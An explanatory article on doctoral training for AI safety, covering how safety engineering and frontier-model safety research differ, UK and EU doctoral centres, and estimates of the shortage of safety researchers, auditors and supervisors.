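# Doctoral training for AI safety and the shortage of safety engineers

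## What doctoral training for AI safety is

Doctoral training for AI safety is PhD study that prepares researchers to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Some students train individually under a supervisor in a computer science department. Others join a programme that admits a group each year and trains engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers partly together. Students on both routes draw on the methods engineers use to make aircraft, reactors and cars safe, and on the much younger research on machine learning, which developed separately. In machine learning, a program acquires its behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote.

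### The terms

*Capability research* is work that aims mainly to make AI systems able to do more. *AI safety* is work that aims mainly to keep AI systems from causing harm, whether by failure, misuse or pursuit of the wrong goal. The two overlap, and plenty of work does both. For example, a training method that makes a chatbot follow instructions more faithfully also makes it a better product. *Alignment* is the part of AI safety that tries to make a system pursue what its developers and users intend.

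*Safety engineering* is the older profession. Safety engineers identify how a system could cause harm, reduce the risk and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. In this field, a *hazard* is a state of a system that can lead to harm. For example, a pan of oil left on a lit hob is a hazard even if nothing has caught fire. *Risk* also takes into account how likely the harm is and how severe it would be.

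*Assurance* means producing justified confidence, backed by evidence others can check, that a system has a required property such as safety. In a lift inspection, for example, an engineer with no stake in the building tests the brakes and cables and leaves a dated record, so passengers need not take the owner's word that the lift is safe. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A leisure centre planning a pool party for eight-year-olds could argue from the depth of the water and the number of lifeguards, and attach the measurements and the lifeguards' certificates, but this would not show that the pool was safe for a party of toddlers.

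AI researchers and safety engineers do not always mean the same thing by "hazard". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science for policymakers, defines a hazard as an event or activity that could cause harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) follows the engineers' usage, which separates the hazard (a potential source of harm) from the hazardous event. A kitchen fire is a hazard under the first definition and a hazardous event under the second. The difference matters when a mixed team draws up a list of hazards, because some members may list sources of harm while others list accidents.

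In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that AI researchers have confused safety with a system doing what somebody wanted. To an engineer, what somebody wanted is a requirement, and safety concerns the harm that others may suffer even when the system meets it. In her example, an automated car is required to get into the correct lane for a turn. It could do this every time and still breach the matching safety requirement, which forbids it to cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared.

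Khlaaf concludes that alignment is not even a subset of safety. That is probably too strong, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* allows alignment to mean alignment with the values of society as a whole, and a car aligned with those values would not force a motorcyclist off the road. She replies that good intentions never replace a risk assessment, since complex systems built to well-meant specifications still cause harm that nobody investigated. For training, her reply holds whether or not alignment counts as part of safety, because a student who can measure whether a model obeys its developer still has to learn how to assess whom that obedience could harm.

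### Two traditions

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) dates safety engineering to around 1950, when space flight and new weapons made failure very expensive. Aviation, rail, nuclear power and the car industry each developed their own version. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, as Feakins and colleagues record, and methods for software followed in the 1980s.

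The work starts from a hazard, such as a hospital syringe pump delivering a drug at the wrong rate. Engineers trace the possible causes back to basic faults (a valve that sticks, a resistor that fails) and then add controls, such as a second component, so that no single failure can cause the hazard. Both the analysis and the controls are specific to a setting. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home it moves among frail people, so engineers limit the force it can apply. In a factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, who need a dependable way to switch off its autonomy before they start work.

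The term "AI safety" at first referred mainly to the long-term alignment and control of a possible artificial general intelligence, a system that would match people at nearly all mental tasks, according to *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025). The meaning then widened. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review of mainly peer-reviewed research, found a broad range of concerns across the development and use of AI, so the common picture of a field focused on the risk of human extinction does not describe its literature well.

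Much current work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. Researchers test what these models can do, attack them to find weaknesses (red-teaming), train them to refuse dangerous requests, and filter their inputs and outputs. They often do this before anyone knows what the model will be used for, so McDermid and colleagues call it "upstream" safety and the older practice "downstream". Upstream safety also covers harms other than physical injury, such as cyber-attacks and election manipulation.

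The standards of proof differ enormously. Downstream engineers may aim for one unsafe failure in a million hours of operation, or fewer. In the frontier-model evaluations that McDermid and colleagues reviewed, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards with prompts succeeded in tens of per cent of cases. They decline to call this unacceptable, since the danger depends on how people use the model, which the upstream frameworks largely leave out.

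The titles "safety engineer" and "safety researcher" refer to different jobs in different industries. In an aircraft or rail company, a safety engineer analyses hazards, sets safety requirements and assembles evidence for a regulator. A safety researcher in those industries is usually an academic who improves the methods for this work, sometimes by studying teams and organisations instead of machines. At a frontier AI developer, a safety researcher runs experiments on models, and a safety engineer tends to be a software engineer who builds the tests, monitors and filters.

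Machine-learning researchers and safety engineers long trained separately, partly because they had little reason to meet. Standards discouraged machine learning in safety-critical equipment, so a safety engineer could spend a career without it, and a researcher whose model ranked web pages had no need for hazard analysis. Machine-learning researchers typically came through a computer science doctorate, while practising safety engineers more often learned on the job and through professional courses, such as those in the University of York's *Safe AI and Autonomous Systems Training*, which the university offers alongside a part-time master's degree in safety-critical systems. Much of what safety engineers know is also unwritten. Khlaaf blames "silos between communities" and practitioners' implicit knowledge for AI researchers' habit of borrowing a technique without the conditions under which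 it works.

Borrowing has since become common. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both mention safety cases in their safety policies, though Feakins and colleagues complain that research on frontier-AI safety cases uses the name but omits much of the method. They write from a doctoral centre in the engineering tradition, so theirs is one side's account. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) makes a related criticism, contrasting the dominant technical idea of safety with system safety, a discipline associated with the engineer Nancy Leveson that covers organisations as well as machines.

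AI safety need not become a branch of engineering. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) points out that many projects aim to prevent harm from AI without using recognisable engineering methods, and that an engineering definition would exclude them. A programme that admits lawyers and philosophers has in effect chosen the wider definition, because a thesis on who should pay when an autonomous ship runs aground would not count as AI safety under the engineering one.

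### What learning systems did to the older rules

Traditional safety standards assumed that a person could take over at any time, that the system did not learn once it was in service, and that engineers knew its behaviour at the design stage and could therefore assess it before release (Pissoort, 2021, *Safer Autonomous Systems Training Network*). These assumptions suited an autopilot with a pilot sitting next to it.

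Autonomous systems cannot rely on a person to take over quickly when something fails. Someone who has been sitting idle in a self-driving car may need minutes to take control, according to studies that Pissoort mentions. The car also cannot rely on cutting the power, the classic safe response, because stopping dead on a busy motorway creates a new hazard. It has to keep working after an internal failure, perhaps with fewer functions, and choose a safe course itself.

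Machine learning undermines the idea that engineers know in advance how a system will behave. Nobody wrote the rules that a trained component follows, and engineers would have to test it in an almost endless mix of weather, traffic and faults. Pissoort quotes a Bosch research chief's estimate that physically validating autonomous driving would take 100,000 years. The figure comes from a speech calling for breakthroughs, and is best read as a claim that road testing alone is not enough. These systems can also cause harm without a fault. A camera system that recognises people correctly 99.9 per cent of the time misses one in a thousand even when every part works, and an analysis that looks only for broken components will miss this risk. Engineers now treat it separately, as the "safety of the intended function", and ask whether a system is safe when it works exactly as designed.

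The assumption about learning after release needs qualifying, because many machine-learning components do not learn in service. The developer trains them, freezes them and ships them, then later releases new versions. McDermid and colleagues concede that safety engineers have historically concentrated on the decision to deploy and paid less attention to updates, whereas developers revise frontier models quickly and users can adapt them further. Feakins and colleagues make almost the same criticism of frontier-AI researchers, and hold up safety engineering as work that runs from first design to decommissioning. The two papers, which share Ibrahim Habli as an author, can be reconciled if safety engineers aim to assure a system throughout its life but have often failed to do so in practice. Students from either field will therefore find no settled routine for a system that changes every few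 months.

Standards bodies have begun to respond. In December 2024 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which covers AI in mass-produced vehicles. BSI, the British standards body, said the document was meant to fill gaps in ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for failures of electronic systems. The new document gives graduates entering the car industry guidance to work from, but is much less useful to those who have to judge a general-purpose model.

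### How a doctorate works

A doctorate requires one person to make an original contribution to knowledge and defend it before examiners. Arrangements vary by country and university, and the table shows typical patterns.

| | United Kingdom | Continental Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Three to four years | Three to five years, usually after a master's degree | Five to six years or more, often straight after a bachelor's degree |
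| Supervision | One or two academics | A professor, often the head of the research group | An adviser, with a committee of other academics |
| Taught part | Little, outside cohort programmes | Usually modest, often through a graduate school | One to two years of courses, then a qualifying examination |
| Who pays | A research council, university, company or charity pays fees and a stipend; some students pay for themselves | Often the university or a research project, which employs the student on a salary | The university or the adviser's grants, commonly in return for teaching or research work |

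These differences matter more for AI safety than for an established discipline. A British student normally starts on the thesis at once, which leaves little time for a lawyer to learn how neural networks work or a programmer to learn how regulators reason. An American student has time to learn a second field in the early years but reaches the job market later. A salaried European post often comes with a project that someone else has defined, which suits funders who want particular problems studied but can frustrate students who have their own ideas.

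A cohort programme admits students in yearly groups and gives them shared training alongside their own research. In the UK the standard form is the Centre for Doctoral Training (CDT). The 2023 call for AI centres was for "cohort-based doctoral education", according to C2D3's *UKRI* notice in Cambridge. The groups are small. One centre planned for at least 50 researchers over five cohorts, or about ten a year, according to the University of Bristol's *University awarded an additional Centre for Doctoral Training in Artificial Intelligence*. The University of Bath (2019) aimed to recruit at least 60, from engineering, social science and policy as well as AI.

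Ten students a year are enough to justify a course that no department would run for a single student. Each student also gains colleagues who will question terms that their own discipline takes for granted, and a poor match with a supervisor becomes less damaging. Many programmes add a placement, a period of doctoral work at a company, regulator or public body. All this takes time from the thesis. A multidisciplinary programme trains people from several disciplines together, but each thesis may stay within one discipline.

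### From 2018 to the present

The European Union funded doctoral training networks before AI safety became a political subject. One of them, Safer Autonomous Systems, began on 1 November 2018 with places for 15 researchers, each for 36 months. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the network's starting point was that assumptions about human takeover and fixed behaviour were outdated.

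UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, dates the investment in the UK's first AI doctoral training centres to 2018, and the universities announced their centres on 21 February 2019. By that October, ministers had confirmed who would host the first 200 students, according to Times Higher Education's *UK names 14 AI doctoral training centres in £370 million PhD plan* (2019). Safety was a small part of the plan. Of the 16 centres in UKRI's *How we work in artificial intelligence*, only the one in Safe and Trusted AI, led from King's College London, has "safe" or "safety" in its title. Bath's centre covers a related subject, Accountable, Responsible and Transparent AI, and most of the others apply AI to fields such as healthcare, music and the environment.

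UKRI announced a second round of 12 centres on 31 October 2023, the eve of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments met to discuss the risks of frontier AI. The round was already under way months before the summit, as the call had closed to outline proposals in February. The University of York won a centre for the lifelong safety assurance of autonomous systems, again the only one in its round with "safety" in the title. The centre comes from the engineering tradition. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Doctoral Training Centre for next generation of Safe AI experts* explains that a York programme on assuring autonomous systems, running since 2018, had identified the need for a supply of PhD graduates in the subject. The new centres took their first students in the 2024–25 academic year, so a four-year doctorate begun in autumn 2024 ends in 2028.

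## How large the shortage is and how to measure it

People who say that AI safety is short of staff may mean that few people work on it compared with capability research, that employers have posts they cannot fill, or that there are too few trained people to do the work that the law requires or the risk would justify.

There can be a shortage in one of these senses but not in another. An AI company with one safety researcher for every fifty capability researchers has a low ratio, but it has no vacancy if it does not want to hire another. A regulator can fill every post and still be unable to inspect a new kind of system because it has no money for more posts. A doctoral programme helps only where someone would pay to employ its graduates. Anyone deciding whether to fund a programme should ask which shortage its founders hope to relieve.

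### How many people work on AI safety

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates the size of the field in 2025, organisation by organisation. Its author listed 70 organisations that do technical research, including company teams, charities and university groups. Of these, 67 were still active, with 604 full-time equivalents (FTE, a count in which two half-time workers make one). A second list had 49 organisations working on policy, governance and advocacy, with 500 FTE. For 2022, the same author estimated about 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers.

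The total rose from 400 to 1,100 in three years, or about 40 per cent a year. Technical staff doubled, which is 26 per cent a year, while non-technical staff grew fivefold, or about 71 per cent a year. More than half of the new workers were in policy, governance and advocacy, so someone planning to train machine-learning researchers should use the technical growth rate of 26 per cent.

The author also fitted a curve to the technical data and got 21 per cent. This figure is low partly because the curve starts in 2010 and so includes a slow decade, but mainly because the author changed how past staff numbers were estimated. In 2022 the author assumed that every organisation began with one person and grew steadily to its current size, but in 2025 that it had always been its current size. The newer method raises the totals for early years, which flattens the curve, and it never counts hiring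 by an existing organisation as growth. Anthropic, for example, has 40 safety researchers in the list, and the newer method counts all 40 from its first year, 2021, where the older one would have counted one.

The 26 per cent figure errs in the opposite direction, because the 2025 list includes organisations that the 2022 list missed, so some of the "new" staff were already at work. Neither figure is a measurement of hiring. For planning, a range of 20 to 30 per cent is about as precise as these data allow.

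The non-technical lists have a similar problem, but there is one independent sign of real growth. The number of researchers who described their field as AI governance on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025.

Readers of the analysis found other faults. One remembered at most 30 people doing this research in 2015, and the author agreed that the model's figure of about 50 was too high. Another noticed that Apart Research appeared twice, with 10 and 40 staff, and the table now shows it once, with 30. A third thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, rather than the 30 listed. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley said it had 18 technical staff, rather than the 10 listed. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge guessed that only about a quarter of its 25 listed staff worked on the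 risks the author had in mind.

The author told readers that the numbers came from team pages, LinkedIn, published work and then "an intuitive guess". The count includes only teams that work full-time on technical safety, so it leaves out an engineer who spends two days a week on it. One reader pointed out that each revision had raised the figures for earlier years, and suggested that the true number might be 50 to 100 per cent higher than the current count, or 900 to 1,200 technical workers. But part of the upward revision came from the change of method rather than from finding more people, which weakens the argument.

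### The ratio to capability staff

A ratio also needs a second count, which AI companies do not publish. In March 2026 the columnist Parmy Olson reported an estimate in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (reprinted by Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*). OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had declined to give her figures, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. The firm found 373 people working full-time on safety out of more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4 per cent.

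Glass.ai searched broadly, considering people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", temporary fellows and participants in bug bounties (schemes that pay people to report flaws). But it will have missed employees who say little about their work online. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the estimates were too low, but again declined to supply better ones. Anthropic objected that safety is part of the work of all its key teams and that the estimate of 119 for its staff "materially understates" the true number.

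The objection is self-interested, but it has some merit. Much work serves both safety and capability, and a search of job titles can't measure how engineers split their time between them. Olson's column gives Anthropic 119 safety staff and the *Growth Analysis* gives it 40, a difference that probably comes more from definitions than from hiring. Glass.ai included people who keep AI tools secure or protect users' mental health, whereas the *Growth Analysis* covered technical safety research and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

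The count of 11,000 employees is a poor measure of capability research too, since it includes salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. Epoch AI's *AI lab job postings* found that sales and related roles rose within a year from 17 to 31 per cent of Anthropic's open posts, and from 18 to 28 per cent of OpenAI's. The count also leaves out everyone who does capability research at Meta, at Chinese companies and in universities.

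The table shows how far the ratio moves with the definitions.

| Who counts as safety staff | Who counts as the other side | People on the other side per safety worker |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, from the *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (85) | Everyone else at the four companies (about 10,900) | 128 |
| Everyone Glass.ai identified at the four companies (373) | Everyone else there (about 10,600) | 28 |
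| The same 373 | Half of everyone else, assuming that the rest work in sales, law, recruitment and so on (about 5,300) | 14 |
| Technical and non-technical staff at all the listed safety organisations (1,100) | Everyone else at the four companies (about 10,900) | 10 |
| Those 1,100 and an assumed 10,000 safety engineers in cars, aviation and medicine | Everyone else at the four companies (about 10,900) | 1 |

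The figure falls from 128 to 1 even though nobody changes jobs. The 10,000 safety engineers are a round number chosen for the arithmetic, not an estimate. The comparison in that row is also unfair, because it counts the engineers who make cars safe but not those who add new functions to cars. Many safety engineers work on equipment that contains no machine learning, and they belong in a count of AI safety only under a very wide definition. A programme that trains people for the car industry would do better to count both sides within that industry and leave out OpenAI.

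Whether the ratio is getting worse depends on similar choices. One reader of the *Growth Analysis* put the growth of capability research at 30 to 40 per cent a year, partly because the number of machine-learning papers had roughly doubled every two years. If capability staff grew by 35 per cent a year and technical safety staff by 25 per cent, a ratio of one to 20 would become one to 27 over a four-year doctorate. If policy staff are counted as well, safety staff have grown about as fast as capability staff.

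Even a precise ratio would not prove a shortage, because nobody has established what the ratio should be. An aircraft maker judges whether it has enough safety engineers by asking whether they have analysed the hazards and whether the evidence is good enough, not by comparing their number with that of its designers. A ratio of one to 28 is a reason to ask the same question of AI companies, and it is more worrying when their staff cannot finish the safety work before a release.

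### Safety's share of publications

Papers are easier to count than people. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classified the papers that ten research venues accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5 per cent of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 per cent). The number roughly doubled every year, growing far faster than staff numbers by any estimate. Researchers outside the listed safety organisations must have written many of these papers, and some researchers may have started describing familiar topics as safety. Papers on AI ethics, which the study counted separately, stayed between 5 and 7 per cent of the total, so including them would roughly double safety's share in 2025.

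Other counts give very different results. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, from a project that tracks research on emerging technology, used a very broad definition of safety and found about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, only about 2 per cent of AI research. Annual output grew by 312 per cent over the period, or about 33 per cent a year, but AI research as a whole was growing too, and ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* had already put the share at 2 per cent for 2017 to 2022. The share is small despite the broad definition of safety because the definition of AI research is even broader. Medical applications alone make up about a tenth of AI research, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*.

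*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covered only research on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. It classed 438 of 3,140 academic papers (14 per cent) and 255 of 1,272 corporate papers (20 per cent) as work on safety and reliability, a category that includes testing and evaluation. Estimates of the share therefore range from 2 to 20 per cent, and no authority can settle which is right. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* explains that ETO chose its own definition because the field has no widely accepted standard for what belongs in it.

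The 20 per cent does not show that a fifth of corporate researchers work on safety, because companies have commercial reasons to keep capability research secret and fewer reasons to hide safety research. Finke ran into this problem in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, which classified 378 publications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by title. One reader replied that what matters is the share of work on frontier language models that goes to safety, and that published papers cannot be used to measure it because companies rarely publish the rest of that work.

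Publication counts are more useful for judging whether universities could run a programme. Doctoral students need supervisors who do research in the field, and a rise from 34 papers to 1,282 suggests many more academics could supervise a thesis on AI safety now than in 2020.

### Posts that employers cannot fill

Employers report a shortage, mainly of senior people. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research, which runs a fellowship that places new researchers with experienced mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. The interviewees said that a senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of the work drops. So even an organisation with money for more staff can hire only people who need little supervision if its supervisors are fully occupied.

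If an organisation has four senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors, it has room for twelve juniors, whether thirty good candidates apply or three hundred. One more senior researcher would make room for three more juniors.

BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* similarly found that hiring managers struggled to find people who could lead work independently. 80,000 Hours' careers guide *AI safety technical research* warns that a shortage of managers makes jobs in the field hard to get. MATS and BlueDot both train people for these jobs, so they have an interest in the findings, but they mostly teach newcomers, and a shortage of newcomers would suit them better than a shortage of senior staff.

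*New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and 7 people on the employers' side. One organisation had received 670 applications for a post in special projects. Another hiring manager routinely found at least 20 candidates per round who looked qualified to go further. Posts still stayed empty for months, and some employers preferred leaving a post empty to risking a bad appointment.

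The number of applications exaggerates the surplus of candidates. If 100 people each apply for 50 posts, employers receive 5,000 applications. Some applicants now use AI to match their CV to the advertisement so closely that the CV cannot be true, and one recruiter found that they could not discuss the experience they had listed. At another organisation, people with impressive records did surprisingly badly in trial work. The 20 plausible candidates per round are better evidence than the 670 applications, although hiring managers judge who is plausible before they have seen anyone do the job.

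The experienced applicants also had trouble getting into the field, which complicates the claim that senior people are scarce. They averaged 15 years of work in fields such as law, government and technology. One went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Five people involved in hiring said that some screening questions, such as which events a candidate had attended, tested familiarity with the AI safety community more than professional competence. Three organisations admitted that they found credentials from outside the field hard to assess.

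Employers may be right to turn some of these people away. Twenty years of running public health programmes does not prepare someone to supervise experiments on neural networks. But the same person might run an organisation's operations very well. BlueDot's hiring managers said they would accept a strong record from another field if the candidate cared about AI risk. Most of the interviewees had responded to an earlier article about hiring, so they probably include more frustrated applicants than a random sample would.

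This evidence suggests that the shortage is of people who know the technical field well enough to choose a research problem and supervise others, not of capable beginners. Employers in policy work told MATS that they lacked people who combined knowledge of the subject with direct experience of government, though MATS held fewer interviews in that field. A few large organisations had enough supervisors to grow but never opened the extra vacancies because of internal limits on staff numbers.

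Universities can do little to increase the supply of engineers who build safety methods into a frontier AI company's products. These engineers must, for example, reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at programming. According to MATS, the companies usually fill these jobs from among their own engineers, because the work requires years of industrial experience and outsiders cannot practise it.

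Demand may also change before a new student graduates. The organisations MATS interviewed expected AI systems to take over routine technical work, so that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to do it and more people with the judgement to direct research. These are employers' forecasts, and MATS had not formally checked the accuracy of its similar 2024 report. Still, a student who starts in 2027 will look for work around 2031, so training students only to carry out other people's experiments is a considerable risk.

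Applicants have even less information. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* argues that people considering a career change cannot see the number or quality of their competitors, and that misjudging their chances does the most harm in mid-career. A funder could help at little expense by asking employers about each post they advertised in the past year: its level, how many applicants met the standard, how long it stayed open, and why. Training would help if few applicants met the standard, but if employers had nobody to supervise good applicants or lost the budget for the post, more graduates would only mean more people competing for the same jobs.

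### People needed for audits and other safety work

Laws can create jobs that employers would not otherwise offer. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state. A public register would give planners a head count they now lack. The UK government's 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance lists a shortage of skills among the obstacles to a market in independent checking, and sets out plans for a framework of the skills that assurance workers need.

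A planner can estimate how many auditors a duty to audit will require by multiplying the number of audits a year by the working time each one needs, then dividing by the time one auditor has available in a year. Suppose ten developers each need one audit a year, each audit takes six people four months, and an auditor has ten working months in a year. The audits would take 240 person-months of work, or 24 full-time auditors. If each audit instead took 20 people six months, they would require 120 auditors, a fifth of all the technical staff in the *Growth Analysis*.

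The number of companies a law covers can affect the demand for auditors more than how thorough each audit is. If a law covered 5,000 companies that use AI to screen job applicants, and each audit took one person a month, the work would need 500 auditors. These inputs are invented, and anyone using the method should replace them with figures from the law and from audit firms.

A student who starts a four-year doctorate in autumn 2026 will finish in 2030, two years too late for the start of the Illinois audits. The first auditors will have to be people who are already trained or who retrain quickly, except for the first intake at the newer UK centres, who should finish just as the audits begin.

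The laws may not last. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin describes a draft federal bill that would stop US states from requiring AI companies to get independent evaluations. He says Anthropic had been circulating the draft. He is campaigning against it, and it is still far from becoming law. But a programme that justified its intake by state audits alone could lose that justification while its first cohort is still in training.

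The number of people needed to address the risk itself is harder to estimate. One reader of the *Growth Analysis* compared the field to green jobs in the UK, which made up about 690,900 full-time equivalents in 2023, but another replied that most of those are not research jobs. The author preferred a comparison with the Human Genome Project, which had about 3,000 researchers, and suggested that a few thousand talented people can solve a major technical problem. The project figures came from ChatGPT with web search, so they deserve some caution. A reader answered that having too few people would be much worse than having too many, which is a fair reason to prefer overestimating but does not establish how many are needed.

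The shortage is easier to measure for one use of AI in one sector. A hospital that wants to use AI to decide which patients doctors see first can list the safety work: analysing the hazards, testing the system on the hospital's own patients, and checking it again after every update. It can then count the hours and see whether its staff have the time and skill. Repeating this across a sample of hospitals would give a figure that a university could use to plan its intake.

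## Why fewer people enter safety than capability research

Several factors might explain why more people go into capability research than into safety. Companies hire most new AI graduates before universities can. Few professors can supervise a safety thesis, degrees barely cover the subject, research money and computing power go to other work, and safety work may bring less recognition. Some people think these factors matter little because capability researchers already have the necessary skills and employers could pay them to work on safety immediately.

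A cause explains the gap only if it affects safety research more than capability research. High rents in San Francisco, for example, don't explain it, because they make life harder for young researchers whatever they work on. Some popular explanations have the same weakness.

### Industry hiring and pay

The share of new AI PhD graduates from North American universities who went into industry rose from 21 per cent in 2004 to almost 70 per cent in 2020, according to a 2023 paper in *Science* by Neil Thompson, Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed. Thompson told MIT Sloan that academics were being priced out of the field. Companies offer graduates more money and far more computing power, so fewer stay to teach the next students, and those who join companies work on whatever their employer wants.

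The share has since peaked, falling from 77 per cent in 2022 to 65 per cent in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Industry took almost the same number of graduates in both years (280 and 288), while the number going into academia rose from 79 to 145. The 65 per cent excludes people who were unemployed, self-employed or doing something else. Including them lowers it to about 63 per cent.

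Two years of data are weak evidence of a trend. The numbers come from the Computing Research Association's yearly survey of North American computing departments. Among all new computing PhDs in the United States, not only those in AI, the share going into industry fell from 63 per cent in 2022 to 55 per cent in 2024, then rose to 61 per cent in 2025. If AI graduates followed the same pattern, 2024 was a low point. Departments also did not know what kind of job 578 of their 2,093 graduates had taken in 2025.

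Computing professors leave for industry too, but more of them retire or move to other universities. CRA's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* attributes 7.5 per cent of the departures that computing departments reported in 2025 to moves to industry, 39 per cent to retirement and 38 per cent to jobs at other universities. Thompson and his co-authors found that companies' hiring of AI faculty had risen eightfold since 2006. These findings can both be true, because AI specialists are a minority of computing professors and the eightfold rise started from a small number.

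Universities also lose candidates who turn down their posts. This was the most common reason departments failed to fill a post in 2025 (46 per cent of cases), while a lack of suitable candidates explained only 21 per cent. Some of those who refused may have preferred another university.

None of this shows that industry draws graduates away from safety in particular. A graduate who leaves academia for the safety team at Anthropic still works on AI safety. The surveys do not separate safety theses from other AI theses, so they don't show whether safety graduates end up in safety jobs. Industry hiring probably does push people towards capability research, because more of the vacancies are there. If a company has ten capability posts for every safety post, a graduate who would be happy with either is more likely to end up in capability.

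The loss to universities matters most for safety work that companies have little reason to pay for, such as checking the companies' own claims. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that industry's dominance has already affected what safety researchers investigate. But the number of safety researchers could rise even as their topics change.

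Pay is a clearer problem for public bodies. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) compares base salaries for senior technical staff at two of them. The EU AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models under European law, pays $52,000 to $109,000. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, pays $126,000 to $175,000. The top of the EU AI Office's range is therefore $17,000 below the bottom of AISI's. Private evaluation organisations pay more than either.

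All of these employers do safety work, so the figures explain why a regulator struggles to recruit but not why a graduate would choose capability research. Pay would explain that choice only if safety posts paid less than capability posts at the same company. Base salaries also understate pay at AI developers, where company shares can be worth more than the salary.

### Too few supervisors

A shortage of supervisors limits entry into safety research more than into capability research. A student who wants to make image recognition more accurate can apply to hundreds of professors, but one who wants to write a thesis on safety cases for language models has far fewer to choose from.

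New supervisors take a long time to train. An American doctorate takes five or six years, and most people then do a postdoc, a short-term research job, before getting a permanent academic post. CRA found that only 17 per cent of new assistant professors in 2025 came straight from a PhD. Someone who starts a doctorate in 2027 might begin supervising around 2035, and their first student would graduate in about 2040.

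A shortage of supervisors can limit the field's growth. The median computing programme awards about 0.45 doctorates a year for each tenure-track professor, according to CRA. At that rate, a country with 20 professors who can supervise a safety thesis would produce nine new PhDs a year. About a third of computing graduates go into academia, so three of the nine would. If one of those three eventually became a professor in the field, and one existing supervisor retired or left each year, the country would never have more than 20 supervisors or produce more than nine safety PhDs a year. By comparison, a field that grew by 25 per cent a year would triple in five years.

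More applicants would not produce more computer science PhDs. In the 63 departments that CRA tracks over time, doctoral applications rose by 78 per cent between 2022 and 2025, from about 19,900 to 35,500, though the number of applicants may have risen less because people may be applying to more places than they used to. But the same departments admitted 15 per cent fewer new computer science students in 2025 than the year before. CRA's *Taulbee Survey 2025* predicts that this will lead to fewer new PhDs in the early 2030s. The number of tenure-track professors also fell at every rank in 2025, although departments plan to hire more.

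The country in the example has two quicker ways to train more safety PhDs. It could double the number of students per professor, which would produce 18 PhDs a year once the extra students finished, but research leads told MATS that quality drops when one person supervises too many juniors. It could also persuade professors in neighbouring subjects, such as software verification, robotics or statistics, to supervise safety theses. If three a year did so, on top of the usual turnover, the number of supervisors would rise from 20 to 35 after five years, and the number of PhDs produced each year would eventually rise from nine to about 16.

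Joint supervision makes the second route easier. A machine-learning professor and a safety engineer can jointly supervise a thesis on self-driving cars even if neither could do so alone. This takes some of both people's time, so the pair can supervise fewer theses than two people who are each qualified to supervise alone.

The jump in safety papers since 2020 suggests that some professors are already switching, because a fixed group of 20 professors and their students could not have written them all. If many of the authors would take on a safety student, the shortage of supervisors is easing faster than the example implies. A funder could check by asking departments how many good applicants they turned away last year for lack of a supervisor and how many for lack of money.

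### What degrees leave out

Engineers distinguish *verification*, which checks a system against its specification, from *validation*, which checks that it meets the needs of the people who use it. For a program that recommends insulin doses, verification would show that it never recommends more than the maximum in the specification, while validation would show whether that maximum is right for the patients on the ward, some of whom may be children.

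Safety and trustworthiness are not central to degrees in computer science or data science, according to Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2023) in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models*. Universities that do teach them often do so in an AI course where students tinker with a test dataset. A student might find that a model recognises skin cancer correctly in 95 per cent of photographs, and never ask whether most of the errors are on dark skin or what happens to a patient whose cancer it misses. Huang and colleagues want courses to include statistics, methods for explaining a model's outputs, and formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification.

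Engineers who never studied safety often have to build models for critical uses. Researchers in AI and in rigorous design go to different conferences and use words such as "trustworthiness" differently, so a student who wants to combine the two fields has to learn both vocabularies with little help.

This is the opinion of people who work on verification, and they cite no survey of what universities teach. Courses may also have improved since 2023, when they gave it. Still, the claim is plausible and easy to check, since universities publish the modules their degrees require. A funder could have someone read the syllabuses of 50 master's degrees in AI in about a week.

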